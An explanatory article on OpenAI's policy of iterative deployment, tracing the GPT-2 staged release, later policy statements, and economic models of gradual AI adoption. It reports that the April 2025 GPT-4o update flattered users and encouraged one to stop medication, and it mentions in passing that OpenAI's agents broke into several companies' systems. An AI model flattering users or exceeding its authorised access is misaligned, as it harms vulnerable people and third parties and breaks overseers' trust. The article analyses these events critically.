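# Gradual public release of AI models as a way for society to adapt

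## What gradual public release is and how it became OpenAI's policy

Gradual public release is the practice of releasing increasingly capable AI models to the public at intervals, rather than building a very capable system in private and releasing it all at once. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, calls this iterative deployment and lists it among its safety principles. The central argument for it is that people, companies and governments cope better with a series of smaller changes than with one large change. OpenAI developed this policy over several years, starting in 2019, when it decided to hold a model back.

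The policy concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Few organisations can build one. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, refers to a handful of well-resourced laboratories. The models in this history are language models, programs that learn to predict text and can therefore write, answer questions or produce computer code. A model's weights, or parameters, are a very long list of numbers that store what it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and train it further without asking the developer.

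### Kinds of release

Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model for its own work, whether or not outsiders can use it. Internal deployment alone can reveal problems. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused access to a model for long-running tasks after limited internal use exposed new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed.

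A limited release gives a model only to selected outside partners. A public release either lets anyone sign up to use it or publishes its weights. A company that runs the model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, tighten the safeguards and withdraw it, but nobody can recall published weights. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz distinguishes "open" from "closed" iterative deployment for this reason. He argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025) that a developer can responsibly move much faster with closed releases, because it has better options if something goes wrong.

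Staged release means releasing one model in parts, by size or by group of users, with pauses to monitor malicious users and study possible harms. Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's report on the best-known case, later described the method in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The monitoring and research generally take weeks or months, and sometimes years, but developers do not always get that long. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, and the weights leaked after 12 days.

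Gradual release, by contrast, is a policy about a succession of models. A company can follow it and still launch each model to everyone on a single day. OpenAI began with a staged release and only later adopted gradual release as a general rule.

### GPT-2, February to November 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, on 14 February 2019. The model could write coherent paragraphs on most subjects. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that OpenAI was withholding the full model, which had about 1.5 billion parameters, because of concerns about malicious use. OpenAI instead released a 124-million-parameter version as an "experiment in responsible disclosure". It then released a 355-million-parameter version in May, a 774-million one in August and the full model in November.

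In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) wrote that OpenAI was worried about fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. They gave two reasons for releasing the smaller models first. OpenAI could study those models before deciding on the larger ones. The delay would also give researchers time to work on countermeasures and the public time to get used to trusting written text a little less.

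Between February and May, OpenAI's staff monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. They found people talking about misusing GPT-2 but no sign of anyone doing it. These people showed little technical understanding, and the staff thought press coverage of the announcement had prompted their interest. The discussion had died down by mid-May.

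When OpenAI released the May model, it also published outputs from all four model sizes so that others could build detectors before the largest versions were out. OpenAI's own first detector was a simple statistical classifier, which it tested on an equal mix of human and machine text, where guessing would be right half the time. The classifier was 88% accurate on text from the smallest model and 74% accurate on text from the largest. Accuracy rose to 97% and 93%, respectively, when the models chose each word from only the 40 most likely options.

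By August, while it was releasing GPT-2 to the public in stages, OpenAI had given four universities and institutes access to the unreleased full model. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, working with Cornell University, showed people news stories that a person had picked from GPT-2's output. In one group, 72% judged the stories credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI wrote in its six-month update that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models. It also estimated that a working detector would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time, while existing methods were right in the low to mid 90s. It had spoken with more than five groups that had already replicated GPT-2. OpenAI published the 774-million-parameter version anyway, and left open the possibility that a partner's findings or misuse of that version would change its plan for the full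 model.

When Kreps and McCain repeated their work without hand-picking the outputs, people gave the 355-million model a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the narrow gap between the last two as a reason to publish the full model in November. It judged the model by the release step, the rise in publicly available capability that one release brings, rather than by how persuasive the model was in absolute terms. The bias tests also supported publishing, as they found no statistically significant difference between the two largest versions on gender, race or religion.

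Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist texts. The resulting models wrote consistent propaganda for each ideology. An improved detector of GPT-2's text was about 95% accurate, which OpenAI still considered too low for the detector to be used on its own. But the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and other developers had already published larger models. It completed the staged release partly to give the field a full example of one.

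Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that their monitoring over the nine months covered public forums and that state-backed groups or skilled criminals would be hard to detect. The lack of visible misuse also cannot show that the delay prevented any, because OpenAI had no comparable model that it released all at once. The team hoped the extra time had helped the public adjust, but this hope is much weaker than their evidence on detection and credibility, which at least came from tests.

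### From one model to a policy

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-3, differently. The model was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, and when OpenAI introduced it in June 2020, the company kept the weights and let approved users send text to its servers and receive the model's replies. This solved a problem that GPT-2 had left open, because OpenAI could now put a model into use and still reverse that decision. Kreps and McCain, writing for the Brookings Institution, expected increasingly capable text generators like this to make democratic debate more difficult. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

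OpenAI published the general policy in February 2023 in an essay titled *Planning for AGI and beyond*. It used AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems generally smarter than humans. The company wrote that it wanted to deploy successively more powerful systems and gain experience of running them in the real world. It argued that a gradual transition to AGI would be better than a sudden one because people and institutions would have time to understand the technology and regulate it while the stakes were still fairly low. OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans if the harms of deployment came to outweigh the benefits, for instance because deployment helped malicious actors or sped up an unsafe race. It also warned that an AI able to accelerate its own development could bring major changes surprisingly fast, and that slowing down might then be necessary to give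 society time to adapt.

Two years later, in March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* set out a theory behind the policy by contrasting two views of AI progress. In the discontinuous view, AI systems stay fairly trivial until one suddenly transforms everything, and developers can only rehearse for that moment. In the continuous view, each system is somewhat more useful than the last, and developers make the next one safe by learning from the one already in use. OpenAI said it now held the continuous view, in which "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It again allowed for exceptions if a model's risks became unacceptable, saying it might confine the model to controlled settings, restrict it to trusted users, or release only tools and technologies the model had developed.

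### The argument over GPT-2

In the 2025 essay, OpenAI also gave a new account of its decision to withhold GPT-2 in 2019, calling it an example of "outsized caution" that came from the company's old belief in a discontinuous world. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research and the second author of the 2019 report, publicly accused the company of rewriting history. In posts quoted by Nolan (2025) in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, he wrote that the release of GPT-2 was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. He said that OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared what it learned at each step, and that security experts had thanked the company. He also said that none of this depended on believing AGI would come as a sudden leap.

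The 2019 record favours Brundage's account of the motive. The dangers OpenAI named were ones that a text generator of the day might plausibly pose, and its report explicitly mentioned giving the public time to adapt. Brundage co-wrote that report, so it is not independent of him, but OpenAI published it as its own position more than five years before the quarrel. Outside OpenAI, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey from Stanford University, likewise described the staged release as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adjust.

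But his description fits the nine months as a whole better than February. MIT Technology Review (2019) reported that OpenAI first decided not to release the model and then revised its stance in May, which suggests that the company worked out the staging as it went along. GPT-2 was also a single finished model released in four sizes, whereas the later policy is about successive models, so "foreshadowed" seems about right.

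Many academics thought at the time that the caution was excessive, and some suspected a publicity stunt. Mowshowitz replies that the fears look silly only in hindsight, because nobody knew what the full model would do, and that the purpose of going step by step is to find out while the developer can still turn the model off. But OpenAI could not turn GPT-2 off, since the smaller versions' weights were already on other people's computers. It could only decline to publish the next size, and this became less useful as other groups trained their own copies.

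In 2019 OpenAI released weaker models while holding back a stronger one, which gave the public time to adapt. If that was a proper use of gradual release, the method includes pauses, and a company that practises it should expect to wait sometimes without proof of danger. If holding the model back was a mistake, the method amounts to releasing models and learning from the results. Brundage feared that the second interpretation would put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to delay, which he thought was a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

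Others doubted the policy itself. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and differ little, and he was not convinced that OpenAI's releases would meet those conditions. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, objected that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before developers have dealt with them. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* pointed out that learning by deploying also suits OpenAI's commercial strategy. This is a reason to want evidence from someone other than OpenAI, though it does not make the theory false.

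### What changed in 2026

The fullest recent statement of the policy is *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which OpenAI's chief executive published on 26 April 2026. Altman puts iterative deployment under the heading of resilience. Society still has to contend with each level of capability in turn, but he now adds defensive work by governments, other companies and OpenAI itself, such as developing countermeasures that work against any pathogen and using AI models to secure critical infrastructure. He writes that iterative deployment is not meant as OpenAI's only safety strategy. He also expects periods when the company will have to solve serious problems together with governments and rival developers before it goes further. Euronews (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's older charter, which stressed the company's own duty to humanity, whereas much of the work now falls to society at large.

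Altman also returned to GPT-2, calling the worry about it misplaced but crediting the episode with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, "one of the most important things we've figured out". In 2025 the company had presented GPT-2 as a contrast to this policy. Altman now described it as the policy's origin, which supports half of Brundage's argument.

OpenAI has since put more conditions on building models and using them internally, whereas its earlier statements mostly dealt with release. In September 2026 Lehane wrote that OpenAI would slow or stop developing or deploying any system it could not sufficiently safeguard. For its new model Astra, the company had introduced an alignment evaluation, which tests whether the model acts as its developers intend, and required it before wider use by staff.

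Altman still holds the original idea. On 18 November, after OpenAI's agents had broken into several companies' systems, he told a conference in New York that the only known way to make the technology safe was contact with reality, as 凤凰网 reported in *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), citing the *New York Times*. Twelve days later he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they hope AI companies will agree on such limits, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

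The steps in that proposal apply to what companies build, whether or not the public ever uses it. The limits would also change with the technology, which Downes (2026), in a commentary on the statement, calls a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He has a point unless someone other than the developer sets the thresholds and decides when the safeguards are good enough.

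## How a release is supposed to lead to adaptation, step by step

Altman's claim that contact with reality makes AI safe depends on a chain of causes and effects. OpenAI's statements since 2023 contain all of its links, and each link holds only under certain conditions:

1. A company releases a model and people use it. The release step has to be small enough that any harm stays limited.
2. People's beliefs about AI become more accurate. For this to help later on, today's model has to resemble tomorrow's.
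3. People, companies and governments change what they do. They need longer intervals between releases than the time it takes them to respond.
4. Experience flows back to the developer and to lawmakers, who correct mistakes. The early mistakes must be ones that somebody notices and can undo.
5. The next release meets a better prepared society, provided that the defences people built against the old model still work against the new one.

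OpenAI tends to combine the claim that releases teach the developer how to make the next model safer with the claim that they prepare everyone else for it. Its 2023 essay moves directly from society's need for time to OpenAI's own need for a "tight feedback loop". In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) treats these as separate benefits. He expects public release to help companies work on alignment and also to alert the public and governments.

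A developer can learn a lot from a few thousand testers and change its own product within a day. Society prepares only if many people see what a model can do and many separate organisations then act on it. Evidence that a developer learned quickly is therefore not evidence that anyone else adapted.

### What people learn from using a model

Altman argues for public release on the grounds that surprise is harmful. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman* (March 2024), he said that OpenAI had shown the world each GPT model in turn instead of building in secret until it reached GPT-5. He wanted people to take AGI seriously and think about how to govern it before they were "under the gun" and had to rush. He made the same argument at Stanford University, in a clip published as Stanford eCorner's *Is Developing AI Worth the Money?* (2024). "AI and surprise don't go well together,"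 he said, and a company that built AGI "in a basement" would not be a very good neighbour. This approach meant shipping imperfect products, and he called ChatGPT "mildly embarrassing at best".

Fridman told Altman that OpenAI's progress looked like a series of leaps from the outside. Altman replied that it felt continuous to him, but he conceded that OpenAI was "somehow missing the mark" in its goal of avoiding "shock updates". In Stanford eCorner's *Responsible AI Deployment* (2024), he added that a major update every couple of years would make the steps too large for more capable models, though OpenAI did not yet know how to release in smaller ones. OpenAI's staff see every intermediate version of a model, but the public sees only the released versions, so the size of the leaps the public sees depends on the release schedule as well as the pace of research.

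Ilya Sutskever has also moved towards supporting gradual release, though he started from the opposite position. He co-founded OpenAI, served as its chief scientist until 2024 and then founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned a "straight shot" to superintelligence without releasing weaker products on the way. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) notes that the company has raised $3 billion and that the public knows little else about it.

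In that interview, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Sutskever argued both for and against gradual release. Staying out of the market lets a company concentrate on research until it is ready to emerge, without joining the "rat race" of selling products and having to make difficult trade-offs. But he also thinks that people cannot grasp powerful AI from a description, because reading an essay about what AI will do does not compare with watching an AI do it. He likened this to a young person discussing what it is like to be old and frail, who can try to imagine it but then goes back to a life where it is not true. He believes that most people who work on AI cannot imagine its future either. Over the previous year, he said, he had come to place more importance on AI "being deployed incrementally and in advance", and this might change his company's plans.

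He did not give up the straight shot, which he said still had a lot of merit. He would reconsider it if superintelligence turned out to be a long way off, or because there is value in having the best AI out in the world. He thinks even a straight shot would end in a gradual release, and that the open question is what to release first. He imagines something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little and learns each job by doing it, so deployment would include a period of trial and error. He and OpenAI therefore agree that releases should be gradual but disagree about where to start. If the first release is already very powerful, the public will begin learning to deal with AI when mistakes can already do serious harm.

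Sutskever's shift carries some weight because his company has no product to sell, so he lacks the commercial motive that critics see in OpenAI's version of the argument. But he offered only his judgement of what people can imagine, without measurements.

In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI wrote that most of the world still thought of AI as chatbots and better search, and called the gap between how most people used AI and what AI could do "immense". ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users by then, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025). Widespread use had evidently not given most people an accurate picture of AI, since someone who asks a chatbot only for recipes learns little about what else it can do.

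The faults of current models may mislead people about later ones. Sutskever thinks AI does not feel powerful to the people who build it because it still makes mistakes, and he predicts that companies will become "much more paranoid" about safety once it feels powerful. OpenAI remarked that daily life kept going after AI passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. People may have adapted to the change, or they may have become habituated because it came in steps too small to prompt any response.

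### What adaptation consists of

Accurate beliefs reduce harm only if somebody acts on them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion. This definition holds fixed what AI can do and who has it. A company that trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, or restricts access to the model, is therefore modifying the capability, and society has not adapted. Climate policy similarly distinguishes cutting emissions from preparing for a warmer climate.

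Bernardi and colleagues trace harm through five stages. Developers build a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Society can step in before each of the last three stages, by avoiding the harmful use, defending against the initial harm or remedying its effects. The authors' example is spear phishing, in which a criminal who wants to steal secrets from an arms manufacturer uses a general-purpose model to automatically write deceptive emails tailored to particular people.

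Avoidance makes the attempt harder or less attractive. Companies can make their staff's names and contact details hard to find, and governments can credibly threaten to punish offenders. Defence applies when the emails arrive anyway. The manufacturer can train its staff to recognise them, install software that flags suspicious messages, and let only a few employees open the most sensitive files, each time with a colleague's approval. Remedy applies once the criminal has got in and sold the documents to a foreign state. If the manufacturer kept some false documents among the real ones, the buyer cannot be sure which to trust. The manufacturer's government can also reduce the incentives for staff to work for the buyer, who may need know-how that is not in the documents.

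These measures take very different amounts of time. Anyone who has tried a chatbot may realise within minutes that they can't tell who sent an email from how fluent it is. A company needs longer to change who can open which files, and it has to put the false documents on the server before a thief gets in. A release can prompt people and companies to take these measures, but they still have to do the work themselves.

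Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which society assesses a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and measures whether it helped. The cycle can stall after the first step, as it did when societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers had become common knowledge. They say people who know about a risk may still fail to deal with it because of weak institutions, poor international coordination and a lack of shared understanding between governments, companies and the public. They also warn that some harms may become permanent if nobody curbs them early. For example, the instability caused by a sudden disruption of the labour market could be harder to repair than the early stages of automation would have been to manage.

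The paper recommends staged release because it gives society more time, but it also describes ways to learn about risks without a public release. Governments can ask developers to report large training runs before a model exists, and developers and outside testers can look for dangerous abilities before the model goes on sale. The American research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H funded work on protecting infrastructure before AI tools for finding software flaws were widespread. But only real users can show how people use a model and what goes wrong when they do.

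### What the developer learns: the GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and made it sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained the episode briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and at more length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

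Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests, checked the model for dangerous answers, had experts on its staff talk to it and tried it on a small number of users. The automated tests generally looked good, and the trial users liked the new version. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

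The only warning came from staff, and accounts of it differ. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers felt the model was "slightly off" but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Three employees told the *Times* reporters that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update based on the user data and later called this "the wrong call".

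The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users noticed the problem at once and posted examples online. ChatGPT told one user that their idea for a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) describes a screenshot in which ChatGPT appeared to say it was "proud" of someone for deciding to come off their medication. Altman acknowledged the fault on Sunday. Late that night OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted roughly five days, at a time when 500 million people were using the product each week.

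OpenAI learned from this release much as its theory predicts. Within two days, the public found a fault that the tests had not detected, and OpenAI could undo the release because it ran the model on its own servers. It then started adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over bad behaviour even when the user data looked good. It also learned how many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

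But the episode also shows that releasing often does not guarantee small steps, because a slight change in a model's capability can have a large effect on its users. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

The rollback also left part of the problem in place. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the late-March version that OpenAI restored was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Altman and other executives had been getting puzzling emails since March from people who thought ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them, but OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. In August, OpenAI replaced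 the default model with a less flattering one, GPT-5.

The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases don't establish how often the chatbot caused the crisis, but they show how the condition that early harms be reversible can fail. Although OpenAI could restore an old model in a day, doing so could not undo the deaths. The company responded within days to a fault that annoyed vocal users, but took about five months to respond to one that affected isolated people who often liked what they were hearing.

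OpenAI learned of this danger without a mass release. In 2020 its staff looked into Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to create artificial friends, and saw signs that some users were becoming dependent on them. Gretchen Krueger, then a policy researcher at the company, told the reporters that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". What a developer learns from a release also depends on what it measures and wants. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT warned all staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Daily use was also one of the measures that had favoured the flattering update in April.

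Under Bernardi and colleagues' definition, nearly everything OpenAI did in response modified the capability. Society would have adapted if, for example, doctors had started asking patients about their chatbots or families had learned to recognise the signs of a delusion. Some doctors and families may have done so, but the speed of OpenAI's rollback is not evidence that they did.

### Why the argument needs continuous progress

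Patel, interviewing Sutskever on the Dwarkesh Podcast, compared AI with aircraft and with the operating system Linux. He said both became safe more because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them than because engineers thought about safety. The comparison is good as long as each failure is small enough to survive, as a single crash is for the aviation industry, and the next version works enough like the last one for the correction to carry over.

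This is why OpenAI ties gradual release to the view that AI progress is continuous. In its 2025 essay, it said the steady growth in models' usefulness was an advantage for safety because the world could encounter slightly better capabilities with each release. It called the release of ChatGPT a "Rorschach test" for people in the field, because those who expected continuous progress saw a chance to learn, while those who expected a sudden leap saw a setback for safety.

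If progress is discontinuous, several of these steps fail together. People who have learned what current models can do will misjudge the next one. Companies and governments will have built defences against the wrong threat, and the developer will have collected data on the faults of a system unlike the new one. The first serious harm may then come from a model too powerful for anyone to learn from safely. Earlier releases would still be useful and profitable, but they would do little to prepare anyone, and any tendency they have to speed up development would still be a drawback.

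The same OpenAI essay called insights from earlier models and other training methods "useful but not definitive" for future systems. Altman went further in April 2026, writing that the behaviour emerging in new models will become increasingly difficult to predict. He concluded that OpenAI should release step by step and keep learning. But if each new model is harder to predict from the last, experience with earlier models is also less useful for preparing for the next one.

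Progress can also be continuous but too fast for society to adapt. Suppose a government needs two years to pass and enforce a rule, while some measure of AI capability doubles every year. By the time the rule takes effect, it applies to models four times as capable as the ones that prompted it. If capability doubles every four months, they are 64 times as capable, even though progress is still continuous. OpenAI has warned of something like this since 2023. *AI progress and recommendations* distinguishes a world in which people have a chance to adapt to AI, as they did to the printing press and the internet, from one in which superintelligence arrives at a speed humanity has never seen. OpenAI does not expect ordinary regulation to achieve much in the fast case, and proposes that companies instead work closely with the executive branches of several governments. Its argument that society adapts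 between releases applies to the slower case.

This chain requires both small steps and long intervals between them, but at any given pace of progress, smaller steps mean shorter intervals. Altman's remedy for public shock was to release more often, which makes each step smaller but gives institutions less time before the next. Frequent releases can still help, because people see new abilities sooner and can respond to the trend without waiting for each model. But they don't shorten the two years a legislature might need to respond. A developer can offer both small steps and long intervals only if AI progress itself slows down.

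## When small steps beat one large step: the economic models

Splitting a large change into small ones reduces harm only under certain conditions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI capability will rise by 12 units, and that each release causes harm equal to the square of the capability society has not yet absorbed. Society has absorbed a capability once people have changed their habits, rules or defences enough for it to stop causing harm. One jump of 12 units causes 12² = 144 units of harm. Four steps of 3 units cause 4 × 3² = 36 if society fully absorbs each one before the next arrives.

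If society absorbs only half of its backlog between releases, it faces 3, 4.5, 5.25 and 5.625 unabsorbed units at the four releases, and the total cost is about 88. If it absorbs nothing, four small steps have a higher total cost than one large step, because people live with unabsorbed capability from the first release onwards. With these numbers, small steps are better only if society absorbs more than about 27% of the backlog between releases.

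| Release pattern | Cost if it is the square of the backlog | Cost if it is proportional to the backlog |
|---|---|---|
| One jump of 12 | 144 | 12 |
| Four steps of 3, all absorbed | 36 | 12 |
| Four steps of 3, half absorbed | 88 | 18 |
| Four steps of 3, nothing absorbed | 270 | 30 |

If the cost is proportional to the backlog of changes society has not yet adapted to, splitting one large step into smaller ones never lowers the total cost. Small steps therefore help only if the cost rises faster than the size of the step and society has enough time to absorb each one.

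Costs plausibly rise this way wherever capacity is fixed. A court or a computer security team can take on some extra work with its existing staff, but falls behind when too much arrives at once. The labour market is similar. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) studies workers who cannot easily change jobs, and finds that when shocks from trade or technology arrive gradually, they do less short-run harm to the workers who lose out. It recommends temporary taxes to slow such changes.

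Other harms have a threshold. If a model becomes dangerous at 10 units of capability, the release that crosses the threshold does the same damage whether the previous model was at 9 or at 0. Earlier releases help only if people used them to prepare.

The three models below deal with a different problem, in which society has to decide how much to use AI while still learning whether it will turn out to be harmful.

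### Learning as time passes

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how quickly an economy should switch to a promising technology that could prove disastrous. Each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. With probability p, the new technology will at some point cause a disaster, which arrives at random at a rate of λ per year. Every sector using the new technology then suffers damage in proportion to the technology's quality, and some sectors cannot switch back. For example, schools that rely on language models may be unable to remove them even if the models turn out to harm learning.

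In this model, society learns by waiting. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming:

dp/dt = −λp(1 − p)

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the speed of learning does not depend on how many sectors use the technology. They do this for simplicity, but they consider it reasonable because people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread.

Call the quality of the old technology O and that of the new one N. Let g and G be their growth rates, r the discount rate, s the chance that a sector gets stuck, and D the damage in that sector as a multiple of its output. If both technologies suit every sector equally well, a sector should switch once

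N − O > pλs × [O/(r − g) + (D − 1)N/(r − G)]

The left side is the extra output from switching now. The right side is the expected loss. It equals the chance that disaster strikes and traps the sector, multiplied by the sum of two losses: the value of the old output the sector gives up, and the damage it suffers beyond what it still produces. Sectors with little potential damage switch first. Adoption begins slowly and speeds up as p falls.

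In their numerical example, p starts at 20%, a disaster takes an average of 20 years to arrive if one is coming, half of the sectors get stuck, and damage ranges from one to five times output. After 20 years without a disaster, p falls to about 8%. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new technology grows by 3.8%, it takes almost 60. Under the rule above, no sector should switch for roughly the first 18 years in the slower case and the first 9 in the faster one.

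A more promising technology takes longer to reach every sector. Faster growth increases the damage a disaster would do, and it makes a short delay matter less because most of the benefits lie far in the future. This result holds only where damage exceeds output. Where damage is smaller, faster growth justifies wider adoption.

Private companies would adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that sector-specific taxes could correct this. If governments cannot set taxes by sector, a "regulatory sandbox" can still improve on a free market by letting low-damage sectors choose whether to adopt and barring the rest until the technology looks safer.

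This is a strong argument for using AI gradually, but it gives little support for releasing it early. In the economic model, time alone reveals whether a disaster is coming, so society would learn just as much if the AI stayed in a laboratory. The economic model also doesn't account for the size of each step. In the faster example, the last sectors switch after about 59 years to a technology almost three times as productive as their old one, and they lose nothing extra by making such a large change at once.

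### Learning only through use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this kind of learning "lab learning" and examines what happens when society can discover harm only by using AI. His model has two periods. Each unit of use brings a benefit b, and causes damage d if AI is harmful. Because d is larger than b, society would stop using AI if it knew about the harm. In the first period it chooses a level of use x between 0 and 1. If AI is harmful, the chance of noticing this in the first period is also x. After a first period with no sign of harm, the probability that AI is harmful falls from p to

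p(1 − x)/(1 − px)

With no use, society learns nothing. With full use, it learns everything.

Suppose that b is 1, d is 4 and society values the second period at 0.9 times the first. (These numbers are illustrative and not from Gans.) Without any learning, AI is worth using only if p is below 25%. If society can stop using AI at will, full use in the first period is worthwhile up to about 39%, because what society learns can justify an expected loss in that period. The general condition is p < (1 + β)b/(d + βb), where β is the weight on the second period. Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but his payoff equation implies a plus.

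In this reversible case, where society can easily stop, the best choice is always full use or none, so Gans's model favours one large step.

The result changes when first-period use is permanent, because society still learns the most from full use but is stuck with the damage if AI proves harmful. With the same numbers, society should now begin with full use only if p is below about 15%. It should choose a level of about 0.69 when p is 20%, 0.5 when p is 25% and 0.42 when p is 28%, and not use AI at all if p is much higher. The chance to learn makes an optimist more cautious, because waiting for more evidence before committing fully has value. It also leads a mild pessimist, who would otherwise avoid AI, to try it on a limited scale.

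Gans also considers spending on defences that reduce d, such as better cybersecurity or tools against misinformation. In the reversible case, these defences make learning through early use less valuable, because there is less damage to avoid. Gradual release and defensive work therefore partly replace each other in this version of the model, although OpenAI presents them as parts of one strategy.

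### Testing on a few people first

Of the three groups, only Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, let the developer choose the step size. A larger step makes an algorithm more useful but its effects less predictable. They assume that this uncertainty, which determines the expected harm, is zero for existing technology and rises at an increasing rate with the size of the step. This assumption comes closest to the squared cost in the illustration above.

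The developer can release the new algorithm to everyone or first try it on a small group, which Guerreiro and colleagues call beta testing. Either choice reveals something about the algorithm's harms, and the developer can withdraw the algorithm in the second period. In the main version of the model, a larger test reveals no more than a smaller one, so the best test is as small as possible.

Each additional user imposes a small harm on the whole population, but the developer bears only its own share. Let w be the benefit to one user, net of any expected harm to that user, and let e be the expected harm that one user causes to each other person. The developer releases the algorithm to everyone without a test if e is below w. In a population of n households, society would want this only if e is below w/(n + 1), where the 1 counts the developer, who also suffers the harm. With 99 households,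 society's limit on e is one hundredth of the developer's.

The developer and society would therefore both release a very small step immediately and test a very large one. They disagree about intermediate steps, which the developer releases immediately and society would rather test. They also disagree after the test, when the developer keeps some products on the market that society would withdraw.

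A cheap and reliable test can also justify much larger steps, because it provides the safety that small steps otherwise would. In one numerical example, the algorithm has a 90% chance of being harmful, and a test reveals with certainty whether it is. The developer chooses a step of 0.6 and releases it to everybody. Society would choose a step of only 0.16 if it had to release without testing, but 10.7 if it could test first, even though it would have to withdraw the algorithm nine times out of ten.

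How well a small release works depends on how much a small group can reveal. In an appendix, Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the chance of learning anything rises with the number of participants, with an extreme case in which the test needs the entire population. If small tests rarely find anything, the developer may have to choose between no release and a very large one. A small trial can also give misleading results, as OpenAI found with the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users.

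The paper recommends that a regulator control both testing and approval, much as governments do for medicines. Taxes on harm work badly because a company cannot pay for damage beyond its means and may disagree with the regulator about the risk. But even a regulator that judges every release correctly cannot make developers choose the right size of step. It could threaten to reject any algorithm that goes too far, but once a developer has paid to build a beneficial one, rejecting it would make society worse off. Developers can anticipate this, and under fairly general conditions they take steps that are too large.

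### Why the models disagree

| Model | What society decides | How it learns about harm | Can it stop using AI? | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | How many sectors use AI | Time passes, with or without use | Not in every sector | Adopt slowly, then faster |
| Gans, reversible case | How much to use AI at first | Only through use | Yes | Full use, unless harm is too likely |
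| Gans, irreversible case | How much to use AI at first | Only through use | No | Partial use at intermediate levels of risk |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | The size of the step and how many people try it first | Through a test or a release | Yes | Test large steps, release small ones |

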